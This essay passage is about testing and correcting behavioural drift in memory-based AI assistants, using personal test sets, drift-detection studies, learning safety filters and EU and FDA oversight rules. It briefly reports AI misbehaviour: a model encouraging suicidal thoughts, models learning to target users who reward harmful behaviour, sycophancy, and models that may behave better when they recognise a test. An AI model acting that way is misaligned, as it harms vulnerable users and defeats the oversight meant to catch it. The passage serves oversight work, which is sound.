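A language model has no bar for the word "probably" that its owner can adjust. The closest equivalent is a saved note, which she can read and edit and which is part of the model's input. But she can't calculate the effect of editing a note, as she could with a change to a word count.

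EluciDebug's highlighting would be worth copying. After every correction, it marked the messages whose predicted topic had just changed. When the owner tells her assistant to stop hedging, the assistant could show her three old drafts rewritten under the new rule, including one with an unconfirmed date. She would then see that the rule removes "probably" from that date before a client reads a draft like it. The help pages on memory from OpenAI and Anthropic describe no such preview.

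### What YouTube's buttons did

A control can also do much less than its label suggests. Ricks and McCrosky's *Does This Button Work?* (2022), a study for Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, used data from 22,722 volunteers to examine how much YouTube's feedback buttons changed its recommendations. According to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*, the test was a randomised controlled trial that counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the user had rejected. Mozilla reports the share of bad recommendations that each button prevented.

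| Button | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Where YouTube would otherwise have made 100 such recommendations, people who pressed "Not interested" still got 89. Even the best button let 57 through.

TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want it to* reports that 39.3 per cent of participants saw no change when they used the buttons, 27.6 per cent said the unwanted videos stopped, and 23 per cent saw them stop for a while and then return. Engadget reports that some participants resorted to watching videos while logged out.

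These results are four years old, and a video that resembles a rejected one isn't always unwelcome. They don't measure how well the controls in today's assistants work, but they are a good reason to test those controls. For example, ChatGPT's memory summary has an option called "Don't mention this again". OpenAI says that the option leaves the original source in place and "reduces future references" to the information, but doesn't say by how much. An assistant might also stop mentioning that the owner dislikes hedging but still leave out the hedges. She can find out only by comparing its answers before and after she uses the option.

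### Thirty requests with an answer key

A user can compare her current assistant with a snapshot from June by running both on a personal test set, a fixed list of, say, 30 requests with a written standard for each answer. One request might be "Tell Mr Patel when his order will arrive. The courier hasn't confirmed Friday." A draft passes if it makes clear that the date is uncertain.

Because each request is compared with itself, it doesn't matter that some are harder than others. Requests with the same result in both versions can't show which version is better, so she sets them aside. If the assistant hasn't changed, each remaining request is as likely to have got better as worse, like a coin toss. With *w* requests that got worse and *b* that got better, the chance of a result at least this bad is

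$$p = \frac{1}{2^{\,w+b}} \sum_{k=w}^{w+b} \binom{w+b}{k}$$

If five got worse and none got better, *p* is (½)⁵, or 1/32. With an unchanged assistant, all five would come out worse only about 3 per cent of the time. The test is one-sided because she is asking only whether the assistant got worse.

| Got worse | Got better | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0 | 3.1% |
| 6 | 1 | 6.3% |
| 7 | 1 | 3.5% |

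Suppose the June assistant passed 28 of the 30 requests and the December one passes 23, with five requests worse and none better. If the user kept only the two totals, Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare them, would give about a 7 per cent chance of a drop at least this large if the assistant's underlying pass rate had not changed. The same 60 answers are considerably more informative if she also knows which requests changed.

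Thirty requests are still too few to reveal small changes reliably. If each answer has a one-in-four chance of having got worse and none have improved, she will find five or more worse answers about 90 per cent of the time. With a one-in-ten chance, that falls to 18 per cent. If only 2 per cent of answers have got worse, as when the error rate across all her emails rises from 2 to 4 per cent, she has almost no chance of finding that many. The list saves her from checking hundreds of drafts only if she fills it with requests where a change is likely to show. I would include about ten deliveries, half of them unconfirmed, and several questions unrelated to clients, such as one about her tax return, in case the rule about hedging has affected those answers too.

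#### Answers that vary by chance

An assistant can give different answers to the same request. Suppose each answer has a 10 per cent chance of failing and nothing has changed since June. If she runs the list once on each version, five or six requests, on average, will still succeed on one version and fail on the other, with about as many getting better as getting worse. The coin-toss calculation allows for this noise, but the noise can still hide a real decline.

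Repeated runs reduce the noise. If she runs each request five times and goes by the majority, the chance that a request fails drops from 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. A majority vote would miss a fall from five good answers to three, so she may prefer to compare the number of good answers. Either way, each request should count once in the tally, because five bad drafts of the same email to Mr Patel could otherwise look like five separate declines.

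She also has to choose the requests without regard to whether the June assistant got them right. If she keeps only its successes and reuses those answers, chance can produce declines but not improvements. An unchanged assistant that fails 10 per cent of the time would then show three declines on average, and five or more nearly one time in five. Even with a sound test, if she repeats it every month and treats any p-value below 5 per cent as an alarm, her chance of at least one false alarm a year is up to about 46 per cent, assuming the tests are independent. A full second run after an alarm would help her decide whether it was real.

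The answer key also guards against a change in her standards, because she wrote it before she got used to the December emails. She should shuffle the June and December answers before marking them, so she doesn't know which is which. If she now thinks the key was wrong about tone, she can change it, but she then has to mark both sets again.

#### Running last June's assistant

In ChatGPT, the June assistant will probably not exist by December. OpenAI says that models generally stay available for 90 days after a successor comes out. When it retired GPT-5.2 on 12 June 2026, it automatically moved existing conversations to GPT-5.5. Even if the owner had kept a perfect copy of the assistant's memory, she couldn't count on having the old model to run it with.

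She can save the June answers instead. For a fixed list of requests, this works nearly as well as a snapshot if she ran each one several times, but she can't ask the June assistant a new question in December. If she also copied the June memory summary, she could paste it into an unpersonalised chat to see how today's model responds to her old profile. The summary leaves things out, so this would give her only a rough idea of whether a change in her emails came from the profile or the model.

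#### Keeping the test out of the assistant's reach

If she runs the list in ordinary chats, the background process may read it and store something about her interest in unconfirmed deliveries. Correcting the failures would be a bigger problem, because the assistant may learn to handle those 30 requests and keep making the same mistakes elsewhere. Its test results would then improve without any improvement for her clients.

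ChatGPT's temporary chats suit this purpose unusually well. They never create or update memories, but she can let them use existing ones, so she can test the assistant as it is without teaching it anything. She should also turn off "Improve the model for everyone" so that OpenAI doesn't use the test to train its models. She should keep the answer key on paper or in a file that ChatGPT can't reach, because its memory can draw on files in her ChatGPT library and on a connected Gmail account.

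Claude has incognito chats, which it doesn't save to memory. Anthropic's help page on memory doesn't say whether Claude can use its existing memory in them. If it can't, a test in an incognito chat would run without the notes the owner wants to check.

Even a well-kept list covers only what she thought to ask. If she didn't know in June that her assistant might apply a rule about clients to medication, her list probably has no question about medication. Thirty separate requests also can't show what happens late in a long conversation. And if the assistant acts on its own, repeating a request may repeat the action, so testing whether it emails the right people risks emailing the wrong ones.

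### Taking a correction back

Suppose the test shows that the assistant now presents unconfirmed dates as certain, and the owner wants to withdraw her instruction about hedging. She can delete the line from the topic file in Claude, or the saved note in ChatGPT's older memory.

The evidence behind the note may remain, though. OpenAI tells users who want to remove something fully to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, and to remove it from the summary, archived chats, library files and connected apps. Deleting the chat alone doesn't necessarily delete the memory made from it, and Anthropic says the same of Claude. ChatGPT also has an option to delete everything shown in the summary and turn memory off. If a user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats.

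A user's preference for firm emails could show up in dozens of chats, and she may need those chats for her records. Adding a more precise instruction, such as "Always say when the courier hasn't confirmed a date," would usually be easier than deleting them. She could put it in ChatGPT's custom instructions, which she writes herself and which OpenAI keeps separate from memory. The old preference would still be there, so she should rerun the test set to see which one the assistant follows.

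A deleted note may also have shaped later ones. Dash and colleagues measured how much of a memory's wording already appeared in the user's messages and the memories from the same conversation. The overlap averaged 70 per cent, and rose to 84 per cent when they added material from earlier conversations. They suggest that old memories may influence new ones. The evidence is weak, since adding more text makes it more likely that words will match by chance. But if old notes do shape new ones, deleting "no hedging in client emails" could leave behind a newer note about her confident style.

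#### Restoring an earlier version

Restoring a snapshot avoids the search for every trace, but it also removes anything useful the assistant has learned since. If the owner goes back to June, she loses the note about the client whose contract penalises missed dates. EluciDebug had an undo button that reversed a user's changes to its word list one at a time, without limit, which is more than the assistants offer.

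| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| See what it has stored | A summary that may omit details, or the older list of notes where available | A list of topic files |
| Get an answer without memory | A temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" | Pause memory first |
| Recover an earlier memory | Version history for saved notes, on some plans | Export the memory as a backup (experimental) |
| Start again | Delete the memories in the summary and turn memory off | Reset, which is permanent |

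A Claude user should export her memory before resetting it, though she may not be able to restore exactly what she had. When Anthropic moved users to its new memory system, it told those who noticed something missing to paste their exported memory into Claude and highlight the missing part. Claude then has to read the old text and decide what to store.

#### When the correction is in the weights

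A correction that has changed a model's weights is much harder to remove, because every later training step starts from the weights that the earlier ones left behind. In the simplest form of training, step *t* changes the weights by

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t(\theta_{t-1})$$

where *g* is the direction that makes the error on that example larger and η sets the size of the step. The catch is that *g* depends on the current weights. If the owner's correction had never happened, every later step would have been different too.

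Subtracting the change a correction made may not undo its effect once later corrections have been applied. Suppose a model has a single weight, which represents firmness and starts at 0, and each correction moves it halfway to a target. The owner's first correction has a target of 1, so the weight moves to 0.5. A later correction has a target of 0 and moves it to 0.25. If she then withdraws the first correction by subtracting the 0.5 it added, the weight becomes −0.25. Without the first correction, the weight would have stayed at 0, so subtraction leaves the model less firm than if she had never made that correction.

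The exact way to undo a correction is to go back to a snapshot of the model from before it and repeat all the later training without it. This is quick for a model with one weight, but it would take a lot of computation for a large model trained on the corrections of millions of people. Training the model in the opposite direction takes less computation, but it may not restore the old behaviour. When Shao and colleagues gave a model extra safety training after its safety had declined, its safety recovered only a little.

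If a developer kept each user's changes separate from the shared model, it could easily delete all of one user's changes, but removing a single correction would still be difficult. When users share the same weights, only the developer can restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's help page on memory describes no way for a user to remove a correction from a model that has already learned from it.

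### The time it takes

Reading a memory summary takes a few minutes. Running the test set takes much longer, because each request needs its own chat so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. Running 30 requests three times each would take the owner about an hour and a quarter, if she spends 30 seconds starting each chat and pasting the request, and 20 seconds marking each answer.

According to Microsoft's design guidance, repeatedly correcting an AI system can be more work for users than doing the task themselves. If the assistant saves a user two minutes on each of ten drafts a day, it saves her about seven hours a month, and a monthly test would take up nearly a fifth of that. She might reasonably test every three months instead, or after an announced change to the model or its memory. More than half of the testing time is spent opening chats and pasting text, which software could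 do, but she would still have to write the answer key.

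## What has to be checked by someone other than the user?

Suppose the owner's test set works perfectly and shows that her assistant now promises delivery dates the courier hasn't confirmed. She decides to leave it that way, because firm emails win orders and most parcels arrive on time. She may have judged her own interests correctly, but a client who takes a day off to wait for a parcel that arrives late is harmed by a decision he wasn't consulted on.

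### Costs that fall on other people

Suppose firm emails bring the owner an extra £300 a month, and she refunds £50 to clients who complain about missed dates, leaving her £250 better off. Five clients also lose £100 each in pay by waiting at home, a total of £500. Better tools for checking her assistant wouldn't change her mind, because the clients' losses never appear in her accounts.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a way of scoring deployed AI systems that brings such losses into the open. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency. The net value of a system, per request, is

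$$\text{RADE} = U - \lambda\Big(C + \sum_k p_k L_k\Big)$$

where *U* is the value of the work it completes correctly, *C* is the cost of computing, retries and human review, *p* is the probability of each type of failure, and *L* is the damage that failure does. If everything is in pounds, λ is 1. Whether the firm emails come out ahead depends on whose losses go into *L*. With only the owner's refunds they do, and with the clients' lost pay they don't.

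Some failures, such as disclosing sensitive personal data, can't sensibly be given a price. Abbas and colleagues leave these out of the sum and set a maximum probability for each, which can't be exceeded whatever the gains elsewhere. RADE is a conceptual framework, so someone still has to choose these limits, and the owner shouldn't choose them alone when a failure would harm her clients.

A user may also never see the harm. For example, a landlord might use an assistant to answer enquiries about flats. If he tends to shorten its replies to people who mention children, it could learn to answer them briefly and late. Nothing in his inbox would look wrong, because families who got a curt reply would look elsewhere rather than complain. An outside tester could find the problem by sending pairs of enquiries that are identical except that one mentions children.

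### Drift the user wants

People may be pleased to discover drift. If the owner rereads her June emails and prefers the curt December ones, an outside tester should not restore the apologies.

A user's approval counts for less when the assistant's actions change. Someone tired of permission requests would welcome an assistant that gradually stopped making them, and might not mind that it now cancels appointments without asking, but the person who turns up for a cancelled appointment would have wanted it to ask. Abbas and colleagues suggest separating writing from acting, so that an assistant may draft the explanation for a refund but can't issue the refund without a further check. A user's corrections could then change the wording without removing the check.

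Deciding what to do is harder when the drift mainly harms the user who wants it. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, people who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. An outsider may see that something has gone wrong, but overriding an adult's choice of adviser is a serious step. A provider could show the user how the assistant's answers differ from an unpersonalised version's and let the user decide. Stronger measures are easier to justify for a short list of severe outcomes, such as dangerous advice about medication.

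### Failures that one person will probably never see

Only someone who can combine many people's results can check that an assistant makes disastrous mistakes in fewer than one in 100,000 drafts. At a rate of one in 100,000, the owner, with 2,500 drafts a year, has about a 2.5 per cent chance of encountering such a mistake in a year. A million users like her would encounter about 25,000 a year between them. To be 95 per cent confident from her own experience that the rate is below that limit, she would need about 300,000 drafts without a disaster, which would take her 120 years.

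Some severe failures also happen to people who are in no state to notice them. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a warning sign inside the model. They recorded the activations of three open models, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. They then compared the activations when each model answered as itself with those when it played characters such as a ghost or a bard. They used the difference to measure how far a model has moved from its usual manner as an assistant.

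Emotional disclosures reliably moved the models away from that manner. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, and the researchers reduced the problem by keeping its activations within a normal range. Users of commercial assistants have no access to activations, so only the developer could monitor them. But the measure follows a single conversation, and a developer would need separate evidence that it also detects changes over months of learning.

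### Telling drift from noise

Chance can mislead an outside tester as well as the owner. If the rate of bad answers rises from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent, a tester needs about 4,000 independent answers from each version to reliably tell the change from chance, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026).

Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, checked a test of a model's disposition (its stable tendencies to behave in particular ways) as a technician would check a laboratory scale. The technician weighs the same object twice, then weighs objects of known weight, and states the smallest difference the scale can detect.

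His test has 30 questions about whether a model turns down resources or access that its task doesn't need, and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. Another 35 items are harmful requests the model should refuse. The model answers everything twice, and a different model classifies the answers.

Comparing the two sets of answers shows how much the result varies when nothing has changed. Kaplan made this comparison for the questions about resources, using 40 combinations of model and settings. He found a statistically significant difference in two of the 40, which is about as many as chance alone should produce.

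He used known amounts of bad training in place of known weights. He fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, replacing a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. He then compared each result with the same model trained only on correct answers, to separate the effects of the harmful advice from those of extra training. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each model turned down unneeded resources.

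| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

Qwen, unlike Llama, can write out its reasoning before it answers. This reasoning hid nearly all of the drift until 90 per cent of the training answers were harmful. In a separate run with the model trained on 75 per cent harmful answers, 256 tokens of reasoning (a few sentences) cut the drift from 21 points to 5. Many products let operators shorten or switch off reasoning to save money. If a provider tests an assistant with full reasoning and later shortens it, users could encounter drift that the test missed.

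Kaplan also reports that the smallest drift the test will detect 80 per cent of the time is 2.8 standard errors, which came to between about 3 and 11 points for the two sets of 30 questions. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. A better judge would help much less, because most of the noise comes from the model's own randomness. Combining several dispositions into one score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run, the average score for seven dispositions didn't change detectably, although the score for turning down resources fell by about 18 points.

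The method is convincing, but Kaplan tested it on unusually crude drift. He trained the models on deliberately harmful advice, whereas the owner's corrections are mostly reasonable. He didn't test closed models or a provider's own updates. The questions look like test questions, so a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass even if it had drifted. To check the owner's assistant, a tester would need to write new questions about unconfirmed dates and compare its answers with those of an assistant that has an equally long but neutral profile.

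### The price of testing every version

Kaplan's full set takes 790 answers per version. The owner gets about 210 drafts a month, so a monthly test would require nearly four times as many answers as her work does. Another model would also have to score each test answer.

Limiting false alarms requires more test questions. If a provider tested a million assistants at the usual 5 per cent level, it would get about 50,000 alarms even if none had changed, half of them for apparent improvements. To expect only one false alarm about a decline, it would have to reduce the risk of one to one in a million for each assistant. The smallest detectable drift would then double from 2.8 to 5.6 standard errors, so detecting the same drift would take four times as many questions.

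A provider could instead ask each assistant 30 questions and give the full test only to the 5 per cent with the worst results. This would take an average of about 70 answers per assistant, but the short test would miss most modest drift. Testing a random sample of assistants would take even fewer answers and show how common a problem is, but most affected users would never hear about it.

### Checking an update before it takes effect

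A shared model needs only one test per update, however many people use it, so pooled learning takes less work to check than personal learning. The check also matters more, because the update reaches people who made no corrections. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a model became softer on everyone because some users wanted validation. The florist could not trace such a change to other people's feedback.

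The developer can train the model twice, with and without the suspect corrections, while keeping the amount of training the same. Kaplan recommends this comparison to organisations that fine-tune a model on data they have doubts about. The developer also needs separate results for different groups of users, because a better average can hide a decline for a minority.

Comparing each candidate only with the previous version can also miss a gradual decline. Updates that each lower the score by one point would usually pass a test that only detects drops of three or more, and after twelve of them the model would be 12 points worse. Comparing each candidate with the original release as well would probably expose the decline within a few updates. Welcome changes would also add to the difference from the original, so someone would occasionally have to review them and approve a new baseline. The test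 questions also have to stay out of the training data, for the same reason that the owner keeps her answer key away from her assistant.

### A safety filter that learns from reports

An alternative is to let the assistant change and add a filter that allows or refuses each action the assistant is about to take. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google and Seoul National University, studied such filters for AI agents. A filter set up before release can't cover every local rule, such as which colleagues may see a client's insurance details, so the researchers let the filter learn from reports of its mistakes without changing its weights.

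At the end of each simulated day, a larger model turned that day's mistakes into general policies, for example that people in confidential jobs may still share public information. Where similar cases had opposite verdicts, the system added narrower rules for each verdict. For each case the next day, it looked up the relevant policies and rules and gave them to the filter.

To limit the damage from mistaken reports, the system holds back each general policy until it has enough support. If *s* reports support a policy and *c* contradict it, its confidence score is

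$$\text{Conf} = Q_{0.05}\big(\text{Beta}(1+s,\; 1+c)\big)$$

The Beta distribution describes how reliable the policy might be, given those reports, and there is a 95 per cent probability that its reliability exceeds *Q*. The system uses the policy only if the score reaches 0.55. With no contradicting reports, the score is 0.05 raised to the power 1/(*s* + 1), which is 0.549 after four supporting reports and 0.607 after five. So a policy needs five supporting reports, or about seven if one report contradicts it.

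The next table gives F1 scores averaged over three benchmarks, two on privacy and one on harmful actions by agents, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the filter.

| What the filter learns from | All reports correct | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| General policies, used at once | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

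The method that immediately used general policies lost the most when some reports were wrong, because one bad report could become a rule that affected many later decisions. Pooled learning carries the same risk on a larger scale. When Kim and colleagues removed the confidence requirement from LiSA, its score with 20 per cent of reports wrong fell to 0.854, so the requirement accounts for much of LiSA's resilience to wrong reports.

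The simulation was easier than real use in two ways. Its wrong reports were random, while real users might all make the same mistake because they dislike the same refusal, and five such reports would be enough to activate a policy. The system also received a report of every mistake the filter made. A real user notices when the filter blocks her work but may never learn that it let private data out, so her reports would mostly push it to allow more.

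Although the filter's weights stay fixed, its verdicts can change from refuse to allow. LiSA lets an operator set a higher threshold for policies that permit things. At a threshold of 0.8, such a policy would need 13 uncontradicted reports. The researchers offer this as an option but don't claim to have shown how well it controls the balance between the two kinds of mistake. For the most severe harms, a refusal that no number of user reports can reverse would be safer.

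### What European law requires

Four provisions of the European Union's AI Act are directly relevant to systems that change while in use. They apply to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market.

- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it.
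- Article 15(4) covers systems that continue to learn after release. The provider must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.
- Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.
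- Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, so that it can tell whether the system still complies.

All four articles apply only to high-risk systems, and whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but a general assistant that drafts emails normally isn't. The owner therefore can't rely on these articles, even though her assistant learns in the way Article 15(4) describes.

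The high-risk duties don't apply yet, either. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

Even for high-risk systems, the rules leave practical questions open. *Who moved my scan?* (Raz, Inbar and colleagues, 2025) points out that hospitals still need clarification on how to oversee a system that teaches itself. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's separate rules for medical devices also lack guidance on continuously validating adaptive algorithms.

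### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed the idea behind Article 43(4) in more detail. The compromise it was considering when Hatherley and Sparrow wrote has become the predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application each time.

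A plan of this kind for the owner's assistant might look like this:

- The assistant may change its greetings, length and formality.
- It must mark an unconfirmed delivery date as uncertain at least 98 per cent of the time.
- Before a change takes effect, the provider runs 150 delivery requests, and the change goes ahead only if none fails.
- After a failure, the assistant keeps its earlier memory and the provider tells the owner.

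An assistant that failed 2 per cent of the time would have just under a 5 per cent chance (0.98¹⁵⁰) of producing 150 clean results, so a pass is good evidence that its failure rate is below that limit. But an assistant that failed only 1 per cent of the time would pass just 22 per cent of the time, so the test would block many acceptable changes. To block fewer of them, the provider would have to run more requests and allow a few failures, which raises the cost again.

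The FDA's guidance also allows local adaptations, changes that differ between hospitals or even between patients, as long as the manufacturer specifies them in the plan. This is the closest existing model for an assistant that develops differently for each user.

According to Raz and colleagues, many manufacturers switch off a system's ability to learn when they deploy it, to avoid having to seek approval again. Doctors then work out for themselves where the fixed system is reliable and where it raises too many alerts. The article is a perspective piece and includes no count of the systems affected. If it is right, though, manufacturers who are allowed to let a system learn will still switch learning off when monitoring the result costs more than they expect to gain. Providers of consumer assistants face no comparable approval process, so they don't have that reason to switch learning off.

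### When a change is large enough to mention

Many permitted changes still affect how far people should rely on a system. Ferrario and Hatherley give the example of a hypothetical system that advises doctors on where to send stroke patients. After eight months, the hospitals' scanners get new software, and the provider retrains the model to compensate. The model becomes slightly more accurate overall and stays within its approved limits. But it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and the doctors' sense of when to trust it is out of date.

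Their June 2026 proposal would require a notice when a system has moved far enough from its starting point. The provider measures several qualities, such as accuracy and stability across groups of patients, and records them as a list of numbers, **m**. The rule is

$$\text{disclose if}\quad \Delta\big(\mathbf{m}(t_0),\, \mathbf{m}(t)\big) > \varepsilon$$

where *t*₀ is the date of deployment, Δ measures the distance between the two lists, and ε is the threshold. A change that takes the system out of its approved range triggers stronger action, such as a new assessment or a return to the earlier version.

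A simple choice for Δ is the sum of the changes in each score, ignoring their direction. Suppose the owner's assistant once marked 98 per cent of unconfirmed dates and now marks 85 per cent, while its success at following her style has risen from 70 to 95 per cent and its accuracy on prices has stayed at 97 per cent. The average score has risen from 88 to 92 per cent, but Δ is 0.13 + 0.25 = 0.38. A threshold of 0.3 on Δ would trigger a notice, while a check on the average would not.

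In the stroke example, doctors would see a short banner naming the affected patients and could tap it for details. Auditors would get a full record. The provider would also keep proof that the hospital had received the notice, so if a patient was harmed after an update, investigators could find out who knew about the change.

The rule depends on measuring the right things. If nobody thought to measure unconfirmed dates, the distance above would be 0.25 and the owner would get no notice. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of measures and thresholds to each setting, and they call for tests of whether such notices improve people's decisions. A personal assistant would need its own measurements, and someone would have to test every version. The notice would go to the owner, so her clients would learn of the change only if she told them.

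### Watching assistants without reading everything

These checks require access to people's assistants, whose memory may hold information about users' illnesses, debts and fears. Abbas and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how much private data the system may send or keep outside the boundary that a deployment permits. A provider that already stores a user's profile could run test questions against it automatically and keep only the scores. No employee would read the profile, and no data would leave the provider. Giving the profile to an outside auditor would cross the boundary unless the user had agreed.

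Even a score on whether an assistant has started helping its user track a partner's phone can reveal what the user has been doing. If people expect their provider to act on such scores, some will stop confiding in their assistants, including people who have done nothing wrong.

For problems that affect many users, the provider doesn't need to know anyone's individual result. Survey researchers have a method called randomised response for asking about embarrassing subjects, and it would work here too. The software on each account runs the test, then tosses a virtual coin. On heads it sends the true result, and on tails it sends "pass" or "fail" at random. If a share π of assistants really fail, the share of reported failures will be about

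$$\frac{\pi}{2} + \frac{1}{4}$$

With a million assistants, the provider could estimate π to within about 0.2 percentage points, even though any single report of a failure might be due to the coin. The software could also show each user the true result for her own assistant. An owner who wants to know about the delivery dates could then find out without telling anyone, but this wouldn't help her clients if she ignored the warning.

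If only the user checks an assistant, their conversations stay private, but the users at greatest risk get the least protection. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to target the 2 per cent of users who rewarded harmful behaviour, and those users had the least reason to complain. If testing were optional, the people who most needed it might never turn it on. This is a strong argument for testing automatically by default for a few severe harms, with the results going to the user first and nobody reading the conversations without consent. The case for monitoring tone or taste by default is much weaker, because few people would be seriously harmed without it.

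Outside researchers would still have to check the provider's tests, and they could work with profiles that users donate, as 80 people did for Dash and colleagues. But volunteers aren't a random sample, because someone whose assistant has come to agree with everything he believes has little reason to think it needs checking.
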